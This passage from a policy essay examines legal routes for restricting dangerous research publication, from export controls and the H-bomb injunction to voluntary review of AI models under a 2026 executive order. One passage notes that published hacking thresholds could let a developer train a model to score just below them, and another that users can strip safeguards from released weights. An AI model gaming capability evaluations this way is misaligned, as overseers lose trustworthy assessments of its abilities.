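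Later that month the office reviewed a draft of the EAR that would have required licences for sharing applied research with foreigners. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1981), it doubted that courts would make a professor get a licence before telling foreign students something useful for overhauling computer chips. It suggested punishing harmful disclosures afterwards and offering optional advice to anyone unsure whether a disclosure was lawful. Punishment could constitutionally cover far more conduct than licensing could, but it comes after copies have spread, which a licence is meant to prevent.

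In 1984 the State Department proposed a revised draft that let universities and companies share unclassified data with their full-time foreign employees, on certain conditions. It still required written consent before anyone could disclose the same data to a foreign student, a conference guest or a friend. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the office called the draft an improvement but repeated its objections. It added that it could not "conceive of circumstances" in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information already in the public domain.

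The State Department issued its final revision on December 6, 1984, without the footnote about publishers. Neither the courts nor Congress had ordered the department to remove the footnote. The department continued to believe that authors needed approval, as its 2015 proposal showed, but it had no text to cite when that belief was challenged in the *Stagg* case.

### Nuclear secrets and the hydrogen bomb article

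Lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret", because the Atomic Energy Act controls it from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has classified it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a new bomb design on her own may be breaking the law if she publishes it. This is stricter than a licence system, in which an author can apply for permission and is entitled to an answer. The Act also lets the government ask a court to block a publication in advance.

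The government did so in 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it, but the editors refused.

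On March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against the magazine. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly stopping it would take away some of the magazine's freedom for a time. The Fifth Circuit later weighed the possible errors in a similar way in the gun-file case, though much less was at stake.

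The injunction lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court reviewed the court's decision, so it does not bind other courts, as Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of AI regulation.

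The case shows that an American judge will stop a publication if the feared harm is severe enough. It also illustrates the objection that a refusal reveals which information matters. Many people had guessed at how a hydrogen bomb works, and by suing, the government revealed which guess was good. Four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted.

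A licensing office can reduce this problem by keeping its refusals confidential and its wording bland. Notices renewing patent secrecy orders, for example, stated that renewal did not indicate the invention's value. This approach works best when few people know that an application exists. It cannot keep the applicant from learning that officials take her idea seriously, and it works badly against a publisher who wants publicity. The objection is therefore a good reason not to try to suppress information that is already partly public, but a weaker reason not to review a method that only its author knows.

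### Australia's publication offence

Section 14A of Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 makes it an offence for anyone covered by the Act to publish technology in the military part of the country's Defence and Strategic Goods List, on paper or online, without approval from the defence minister or an official acting for the minister. Approval depends on whether publication would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a large fine, or both.

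The offence does not cover technology that is already lawfully public or that is on the dual-use part of the list. The minister can, however, prohibit a particular dual-use publication by notice. If the toxin company were Australian and its method were on the dual-use part, it could publish without asking permission unless it had received such a notice. This division is sensible because most university research that involves listed technology is dual-use.

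Amendments that took effect in September 2024 left this offence in place. They mainly added controls on supplying listed technology to foreign people inside Australia and on passing it on abroad, with exceptions for fundamental research and for many dealings with the United Kingdom and the United States. Parliament wrote those exceptions for supplies, and they suit publication poorly because a paper on an open website reaches every country at once. The research exception may therefore not allow an Australian author to publish military technology.

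Australia's experience is little guide to whether such a law would survive a constitutional challenge in the United States, because Australia's constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment, only an implied freedom of political communication. It is also hard to judge how well the offence works, because there has been no well-known prosecution under it. Authors may be complying, or they may have nothing to publish that it covers.

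### What American courts would require

In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Lawyers still treat those words as the test for banning a particular publication, and very few publications would meet it.

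Mark and Scher distinguish such bans from licensing schemes, which courts may allow if they include procedural safeguards. Those safeguards come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland prosecuted him, though it admitted that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship law gave him too little protection.

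The Court set three conditions. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court. The court must then decide promptly. Maryland's law did not meet these conditions, because the cinema owner had to start the court case and the judges had no deadline. Later decisions also require clear standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence merely because he dislikes the message.

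These safeguards are probably necessary for a licence to publish science, but they may not be enough. Maryland's censors were looking for obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect, but there is no established exception for dangerous science. Even a fast and fair office would therefore need a reason that meets a test close to Justice Stewart's before it could refuse a paper. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly advised in 1981 that the EAR could require a licence only for disclosures "very likely to produce grave harm".

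Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing the release of AI models. They argue that safety tests concern what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses, so courts would review a testing requirement under a more lenient standard. They also doubt that model weights are speech. If a court disagreed, they would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid teaching law and peacemaking to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But that ban applied to people who worked with the groups and not to independent speech, so it looks more like *Edler* than like a rule for authors who publish to everyone.

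### Bernstein and Junger

The courts came closest to deciding these questions for export controls in two cases about encryption. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department said he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In December 1996 a federal judge in California held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. About nine months earlier, the judge in *Karn* had upheld the control on a disk of encryption code.

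Most encryption then came under the EAR, so Bernstein challenged those rules too and won again. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The majority treated source code as speech, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other, and then tested the rules against the *Freedman* conditions. It found that officials had almost no limits on their discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused a licence could not get meaningful review in court.

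In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. The case returned to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against what Bernstein was doing. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding on any court, though its account of what was wrong with the licensing procedure is still persuasive.

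Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing code but needed a licence for the electronic programs. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The court did not decide whether the licence requirement was valid, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the export rules, which had since been relaxed.

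Neither case settled whether the government can require a licence to publish dangerous code, but both suggest that BIS could not simply extend its ordinary licensing procedure to scientific papers. That procedure gives officials wide discretion, and the export control statute still exempts their decisions from the usual court review. A publication licence would need its own procedure, which only Congress can fully provide.

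### Whether a licence is worth the trouble

The best argument for licensing is that no other policy can stop an unwilling publisher before the harm becomes irreversible. *The Progressive*'s editors had heard the government's concerns and rejected them, so more advice would not have changed their minds. Punishing them after publication could not have made the information secret again.

A licence requirement mainly restrains people who dislike the rule but will obey it. Someone willing to break the law can upload a file without applying, and officials won't find out until it is public. Judge Warren could act in time only because the magazine had shown its draft to the government. Licensing is therefore more effective against companies, universities and journals, which have money and staff to lose, than against anonymous individuals. It is still useful, because these kinds of organisations do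 much of the expensive research.

Critics say that no office could read everything scientists write. A wide trigger would be unworkable for that reason, and also because it would stop too many harmless papers. Suppose that 10 papers in 100,000 are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous papers but wrongly stop 1% of the harmless ones. If they reviewed all 100,000, they would stop 9 dangerous papers and about 1,000 harmless ones. If a narrow trigger sent them only 500 papers, including all 10 dangerous ones, they would still catch 9 but would wrongly stop only about 5. The improvement comes from the trigger, since the reviewers are equally accurate in both cases. In practice a narrow trigger will miss some dangerous papers, but a wide one would do so much damage to harmless research that it would be unlikely to last.

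The objection about expertise is harder to answer. In 1980 the mathematician Cipher Deavours complained to the head of a committee considering limits on cryptography papers that most of its members knew almost nothing about the subject. He compared this to asking biologists to assess research in physics. He enclosed a German message from the First World War that the government had classified as secret, although elementary methods for solving such ciphers were common knowledge by 1914. His letter is in the record published by the House Committee on Government Operations. An office can hire specialists or borrow them from government laboratories. But in a new field the people best able to judge a paper may be its author's competitors, who would see the results early. An office that cannot find independent reviewers for a subject should not license papers on it.

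A short delay does little harm. In the earlier example, a year's delay reduced the value of work worth 100 by 10, so a month's review would reduce it by less than 1. Journals usually take longer than a month, and the office could review the paper during that time. The greater danger is a delay with no end date. Bernstein first asked about his program in 1992, and more than four years passed before a judge struck down the licence requirement. A fixed deadline, with silence counting as approval, removes most of this risk, but the office will sometimes run out of time on a paper it should have stopped.

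Whether refusing a licence is worthwhile often depends on whether the work can be published from abroad. A foreign laboratory doesn't need an American licence, and an American researcher can sometimes move or let a foreign co-author publish. Allied governments could adopt matching rules, and some, like the Dutch, already have a basis for them in their export laws. Agreement among a few allies would help if nearly everyone able to do the work worked in those countries. Otherwise, the office should assume that the work will soon appear elsewhere, and that a refusal will achieve almost nothing unless a few months of delay would let someone prepare a defence.

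A licence requirement is therefore defensible for a few unpublished weapon methods, but it is a poor way to regulate a whole field.

### A checklist for a narrow licence rule

A legislature that wants such a rule should be able to answer yes to each of these questions.

- Does the law itself create the licence requirement, so that no agency has to stretch an older statute to cover publication?
- Does the trigger name specific methods or files whose misuse could kill very many people, in terms that an author can apply without asking?
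- Does the rule exclude information that is already public, including information published abroad?
- Can the office call on specialists who understand the work and do not compete with its author?
- May the author publish if the office has not gone to court within a short period, such as 30 days?
- Does the government have to prove in court that publication would very probably cause grave harm?
- Must the office consider cuts or limited access before it refuses the whole work?
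- Does every refusal expire within a year unless the government shows again that the danger remains?
- Does the criminal penalty apply only to people who knew that they needed a licence?

The clearest sign that licensing is failing would be refused work that soon appears elsewhere, because the author then bears the burden and the public gets no protection. The government should record how long each refusal kept the information scarce. If applications rise steeply while refusals stay rare, the trigger for requiring a licence is probably too broad, or authors are applying out of fear. Missed deadlines and frequent defeats in court would suggest that the office lacks staff or good judgment. Researchers who leave the subject or move abroad are a more serious warning, but harder to count because they never file an application.

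If no licence is ever refused, it is hard to tell whether the rule is deterring dangerous work or only collecting harmless papers. Officials will tend to prefer the first explanation. If the whole law expired after perhaps five years, they would have to show legislators some evidence for that explanation when they asked for the law to be renewed.

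## Asking researchers and companies to submit to voluntary review

Voluntary review avoids most of the constitutional problems with licensing, because an author who disagrees with the reviewers can publish anyway. It works only if people are willing to submit their work and take the reviewers' advice. The American government asked cryptographers to do this in the 1980s and asked AI companies in 2026.

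### How the procedure works

Suppose the company with the toxin method needs no licence to publish, but a government office offers to read its manuscript first. Before submitting to a journal, the company sends the office its draft and any data and code it plans to release. Specialists judge what the paper would let readers do that they couldn't do already. For an AI model, reviewers need to use the model itself rather than rely on a description. If the developer plans to release the weights, reviewers should also test a version without safeguards, because users can remove them.

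The reviewers might advise the company to publish the paper as it stands, to cut the steps that make the method reliable, or to wait until a treatment exists. They might also suggest publishing the findings but giving the full protocol only to vetted people. In the worst case, they might advise against publishing at all.

If the company disagrees, it can argue its case, go to an appeal panel if the scheme has one, and in the end publish. Nobody can fine it for that. However, a journal with its own reviewers can turn the paper down, and officials who fund the company's research may hold the decision against it. This pressure makes authors more likely to follow the advice, but it also makes the review less voluntary.

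### The cryptography papers of the 1980s

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, almost no one else in the United States worked on cryptography, but then university researchers began to publish strong ciphers. The agency feared that a paper might expose a weakness in a code the United States used, or prompt a foreign government to replace a cipher that the NSA could read.

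The government had little legal power to stop cryptography papers. The Justice Department doubted that the ITAR could constitutionally restrain them, and patent secrecy orders affected only people who applied for patents. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device. It lifted the order within months, after he and his university protested.

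The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then proposed talks with academics. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, the committee whose expertise Cipher Deavours questioned. Most of its members came from universities and from mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel took part. The group considered compulsory review under a new law, but in February 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review.

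Under this plan, the NSA would tell researchers what kinds of work worried it and invite them to send in manuscripts. It would answer promptly and explain any request for changes as far as secrecy allowed. An author who objected could go to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and authors and publishers would be free to ignore both the committee and the NSA.

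Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought the restraints were unnecessary and would discourage civilian research at a time when banks and other businesses needed good cryptography. In his view, the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. Later events supported his argument, as online commerce came to depend on ciphers that academics had designed and attacked in public. But his argument doesn't resolve the agency's fear, since foreign governments could read the same papers.

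The number of papers submitted during the 1980s is uncertain but was probably in the low hundreds. The NSA seems to have asked for changes to only a few. That could mean that the reviewers were reasonable, or that authors with worrying papers didn't submit them.

The practice faded as the field grew. Many of the new authors worked abroad or had no relationship with the NSA, and they gained nothing by submitting papers. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but somebody who already had a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it online.

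### The June 2026 order on AI models

The government was already testing AI models by agreement before 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that other companies later joined and the centre has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other leading developers.

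On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to set up a further review process, focused on hacking ability, within 60 days. The NSA's director decides, with the help of classified tests, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision while the model is still in development. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two choose together and which might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

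The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no minimum period between that release and the public one. PBS suggests that companies might have found a longer review too burdensome. Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

The order required agencies to design the tests and the framework, but a developer can decline to take part or release its model against official advice. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a company whose secrets were leaked by officials would need to sue under a contract or another law. Companies that join may have signed such contracts, but the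 White House has not published the framework.

Developers also stage releases voluntarily. On September 1, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Staging a release is fairly easy for a company that runs the model on its own computers, because it can widen, narrow or withdraw access as it learns more.

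### What companies promised in the September accord

On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four recommendations. A company should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and block them from launching cyberattacks. It should put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, hire an outside auditor to check that they work, and form an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

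None of these recommendations requires a company to show a model to the government or to delay a release. The auditor checks the company's controls and doesn't advise on whether to release a particular model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Those terms were deliberate, since the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

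The accord is voluntary. On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to have their safety teams and outside auditors in place by December 31, which at least gives the public a date to check. A public promise can also have some legal force, because a company that told customers or investors it had an independent auditor when it had none might be liable for deceiving them.

### Two companies and a flaw in internet cryptography

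On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

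They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. Both now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

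Anthropic had handled a similar discovery very differently in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. It makes sense to publish such attacks and withhold those that threaten systems in use, and Anthropic did so without a licensing office to classify them.

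The December case is good evidence that a few rich competitors can hold back from publishing together. Each company could have gained prestige by publishing first, and no known law or order stopped either of them. Their small number also helped. At the 5% error rate used earlier, the chance that at least one holder wrongly publishes is about 10% with two holders and 64% with twenty.

It is too early to tell whether the secret will last. Two companies found these weaknesses independently, so a third group may well find them too, and the statement acknowledges that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The announcement gives any such group some help by revealing that there is something to find and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. The companies could hardly have avoided this, since few organisations will replace their encryption without a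 reason. Their restraint will have been worthwhile if enough important systems switch before somebody else publishes or uses an attack.

The case also can't show what happens when a company and the government disagree, because there is no sign that they did. The companies also gave up little by withholding the method, since they sell access to AI models and could still announce the discovery. A company that had to postpone a major product would face a harder choice.

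Secrecy made the danger hard for outsiders to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But bitcoin owners still could not tell from the companies' statement whether the discovery affected the mathematics behind their signatures.

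### What makes voluntary review work

A small number of holders helps practically as well as statistically, because officials can telephone two companies but not everyone who might write a cryptography paper.

Review can reduce mistakes even if some laboratories don't take part. In the earlier example, ten laboratories have the same dangerous result, and the chance that at least one wrongly publishes is about 40%. Suppose eight of them follow one reviewer, who has the same 5% chance of being wrong as each laboratory, while the other two decide alone. The chance of publication falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. This assumes that the two outsiders would publish only by mistake. If either is determined to publish, review can at most delay publication.

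Authors also need to trust the reviewers, and in 1981 they had good reason not to. The NSA benefited from weak foreign ciphers, so the agency could see harm in a paper that strengthened everyone's encryption, even when its author saw it as useful. In December 2026 the two sides' interests were closer, because the companies and the government all use the affected kinds of cryptography.

Some conflict of interest remains, because anyone who reports a flaw to the government may be reporting it to an agency that also breaks codes. The NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum standards, which suggests that it put defence first in this case. A separate reviewer with no code-breaking role would still be easier to trust, but would probably have less expertise.

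A quick review matters most when competitors are close. A month's review does the public little harm, but it can seriously hurt a company if a competitor that skipped the review launches first. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for potentially record-breaking share offerings in September. Investors who want fast growth may not reward caution. The best remedy is for the main competitors to accept the same waiting period. Reviewers can also offer something in return, such as free expert testing or early warning of flaws that others have found.

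### How voluntary review fails

The people who most need review are the least likely to ask for it. The editors of *The Progressive* showed officials their hydrogen bomb article, but someone who expects an objection can choose not to submit. The Congressional Research Service similarly says the June order will have gaps in its coverage if major developers decline to take part. Voluntary review can therefore help careful people avoid mistakes, but it is a poor defence against anyone who wants the information made public.

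Voluntary review can also fail by becoming compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the June order as voluntary in form but notes the extensive procedures it creates, including the classified tests and a government-managed review period. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asks whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. Officials would not have to threaten anyone openly, because a company that sells to the government, or needs its permission for something else, has reason to keep them happy.

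Section 3(c) gives only limited protection against this. It prevents officials from treating the order's section on AI models as authority for a licence requirement, but it does not remove their powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models. After that, any company deciding whether to accept official advice had to consider what else the government might do.

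In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had run an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. It could not ban a book, but its letters mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. Officials may still try to persuade, so a voluntary review can lawfully end in strong advice, but it becomes much harder to defend if the reviewers hint that a company will suffer for ignoring them.

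Secrecy about the criteria also favours companies that already have a relationship with the government. *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when the framework was ready in August, the White House showed it to selected companies but had no plans to publish it. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were (Fortune, 2026).

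A small developer in this position can't tell whether its model needs review, or design its own tests to match the official ones. It may spend money on unnecessary precautions or miss a danger that a better-informed rival would have caught. Trusted partners also gain a commercial advantage, since a business that gets a powerful model weeks early can find and fix its own weaknesses before its competitors can. Established developers help choose these partners, so they could favour their own customers.

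The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses officials worry about most. But the White House could say what kinds of model it wants to see, how a company applies, how long an answer takes and how it selects partners without revealing the tests. Under the 1981 plan, the NSA was supposed to give authors at least that much guidance.

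## Leaving publication free and controlling what remains

Since 1985 the United States has largely accepted the gap for university research, leaving publication free and controlling people, materials and equipment instead. It chose this policy after a committee looked for evidence that open science was helping to arm the Soviet Union.

### The Corson report

In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for a National Academies study of whether scientists should face tighter limits on what they told foreigners. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which presents the findings, is usually known as the Corson report, after Dale Corson, the former Cornell University president who chaired the panel.

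The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that a significant part of this had damaged national security. But nobody could show it a documented case of serious loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. According to the National Academies, more of the significant losses came through legal purchases of equipment, spying, illegal trade and resale through other countries. The panel also doubted that the Soviet military could use academic results quickly, because its weapons designers were conservative and secrecy separated them from the researchers who understood foreign papers.

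This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Reading a journal in a Moscow library is much harder to detect than the theft of a machine, so documented cases would be rare even if papers had helped Soviet engineers a good deal. The panel conceded that a substantial volume of information had reached the Soviet Union through open science. It was also asking about the near-term strength of a rival superpower, so its findings are of little use for judging the risk from a small group that wants to poison a city.

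The panel's explanation has held up better than its search for cases. The panel distinguished scientific results from "know-how", the practical techniques that make a process work. People rarely convey know-how well in writing or a short conversation. They learn it by working for a long time alongside someone who has it. The panel was therefore especially concerned about foreign visitors who joined high-technology projects.

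It also argued that secrecy can harm defence, because restrictions would drive good researchers and students away from the fields that matter most to it, and errors would last longer without outside criticism. By contrast, the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s had helped give the United States its lead in electronics, which the panel called "security by accomplishment".

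It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

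The government could consider classifying work that would soon lead to military products. For a small "gray area" of other work that met all four conditions, the panel would have allowed written agreements with universities. The agreements could exclude nationals of named countries from a project and give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel did not want agencies to use the EAR or the ITAR for this purpose.

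### What Directive 189 requires

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued on September 21, 1985, dropped the grey area. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), requires an agency that wants to control the results of federally funded fundamental research to classify them. The agency must consider classification before it awards a grant and review its grants periodically afterwards. If it does not classify the research, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

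Researchers can plan around a rule like this because they know before they start whether the work is secret. The rule works less well for unexpected results. The agency can still classify the work later, but by then the researchers may have sent drafts to many people in their field.

The directive applies only to research that the government pays for, so it does not protect the biotechnology company that developed its toxin method with its own money. Officials usually cannot classify such a method either, because the president's secrecy order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

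The exception for statutes is wide because the export control laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive contained a loophole. In practice, the EAR's exclusion for fundamental research closes much of the gap, but BIS wrote that exclusion and could narrow it.

### Whether the directive still stands

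The directive is still in force. In November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the national security adviser wrote that it "shall remain in effect" while the new administration reviewed its export controls (Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*). In 2010 the Department of Defense promised not to restrict the results of unclassified fundamental research except under statutes, regulations or executive orders. Reagan's directive had made an exception only for statutes. The department, now called the Department of War, still takes its definition of fundamental research from the directive.

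The rules on whom researchers may work with have changed. The Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) bars funding for university research done in collaboration with an organisation on any of 13 government lists, or with its equipment. The department does not refuse a grant solely because a researcher has written a paper with someone from such an organisation, but it may require precautions. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) also includes plans for automated vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of agency-funded projects.

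Congress has pushed for these limits. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, counted about 1,400 papers over two years that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. It linked more than 700 of them to China's defence research and industrial base. These counts measure collaboration, not harm, and anyone could read the papers. But they are a fair reason for concern if the Corson panel was right that know-how passes between people who work together.

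Universities and scientific societies think some of the restrictions go too far. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has dropped some of its most controversial grant proposals but still faces calls to revise its security policies. None of these restrictions requires scientists to get a licence before publishing, so a scientist who loses a grant over her collaborators can still publish what she knows.

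### Helping a weapons programme

Section 744.6 of the EAR applies to what people do, whatever information they use. It requires a US person to get a licence before supporting work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. Support includes any service the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). No controlled item has to change hands, so a consultant can break the rule by explaining published information.

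US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule does not cover a French consultant working from Paris.

The ban's geographic reach also depends on the kind of weapon. The ban on helping with chemical and biological weapons applies everywhere, but the nuclear part leaves out certain countries and the missile part covers only some. Ordinary guns and hacking tools are not on the list, although a separate clause covers support for the military intelligence services of certain countries.

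The government also has to show that the person knew about the weapons work. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that such work is highly probable, so a consultant cannot protect himself by refusing to ask obvious questions.

Publishing a paper for everyone does not seem to be a service to any particular programme, even if the author suspects that someone in one will read it. But the EAR do not define "service", and the uncertainty worries careful people. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS to confirm that the rule does not cover good-faith tests of AI models for biological risk.

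### Defence services under the ITAR

The ITAR have a similar rule for military items. A US person needs DDTC's approval to provide a "defence service", which means helping foreigners design, make, repair or use anything on the Munitions List. The approval normally takes the form of an agreement that names the parties and describes the work.

The eCFR text leaves public domain information uncontrolled, but section 124.1(a) of the same regulations requires approval for a defence service even if the US person providing it relies only on such information. In 2011 the State Department proposed to exempt this kind of help but never adopted the change.

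The rule therefore covers an engineer who uses published textbooks to fix a foreign army's missile. It probably does not cover a professor who teaches from the same textbooks to a class that includes foreign students, because she is teaching general principles and not helping anybody with a particular weapon. Much real advice falls between these cases, and DDTC initially decides whether the rule covers it.

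### Sanctions and informational materials

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. Once OFAC lists a person or organisation as blocked, Americans generally may not provide them with goods, money or services. Some listings target people who spread weapons of mass destruction. A listing is useful because the government does not have to prove that a particular service helped with a weapon. But a weapons programme can get around it by using a front company that OFAC has not yet identified.

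Congress has limited this power since 1988. The law behind most sanctions programmes does not let the president block trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. This limit, known as the Berman Amendment, has exceptions, including one for some information that the export control laws restrict for non-proliferation reasons.

OFAC reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist in full. An American may send a blocked organisation a published article but may not write one at its request, and OFAC has treated substantial improvements to someone else's work as a service. In 2003 it told the IEEE, an engineering society, that editing papers by authors in Iran could require a licence. Publishers protested, and in 2004 OFAC accepted the society's peer review and editing and later that year issued a general licence for ordinary publishing.

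A lecture can cross this line. In 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. His lawyers argued that he had given a general talk based on public information. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the sanctions, and a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a June 2026 lawsuit that tests the exemption again. A company argues that an AI model and its answers are informational materials. Under OFAC's reading of the exemption, the argument looks weaker for the answers than for the model, because the model composes each answer on request.

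### Materials, equipment and DNA orders

Physical controls do not depend on keeping the method secret. The Commerce Control List covers many pathogens, toxins and chemical ingredients, and equipment such as certain fermenters. Section 744.4 of the EAR covers everything else within BIS's jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will go into a chemical or biological weapon. Inside the United States, laboratories must register with the government before handling the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

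Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of published knowledge that is useless without a controlled material. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years they produced a design the laboratory considered credible. But building the bomb would have required enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes an industrial plant.

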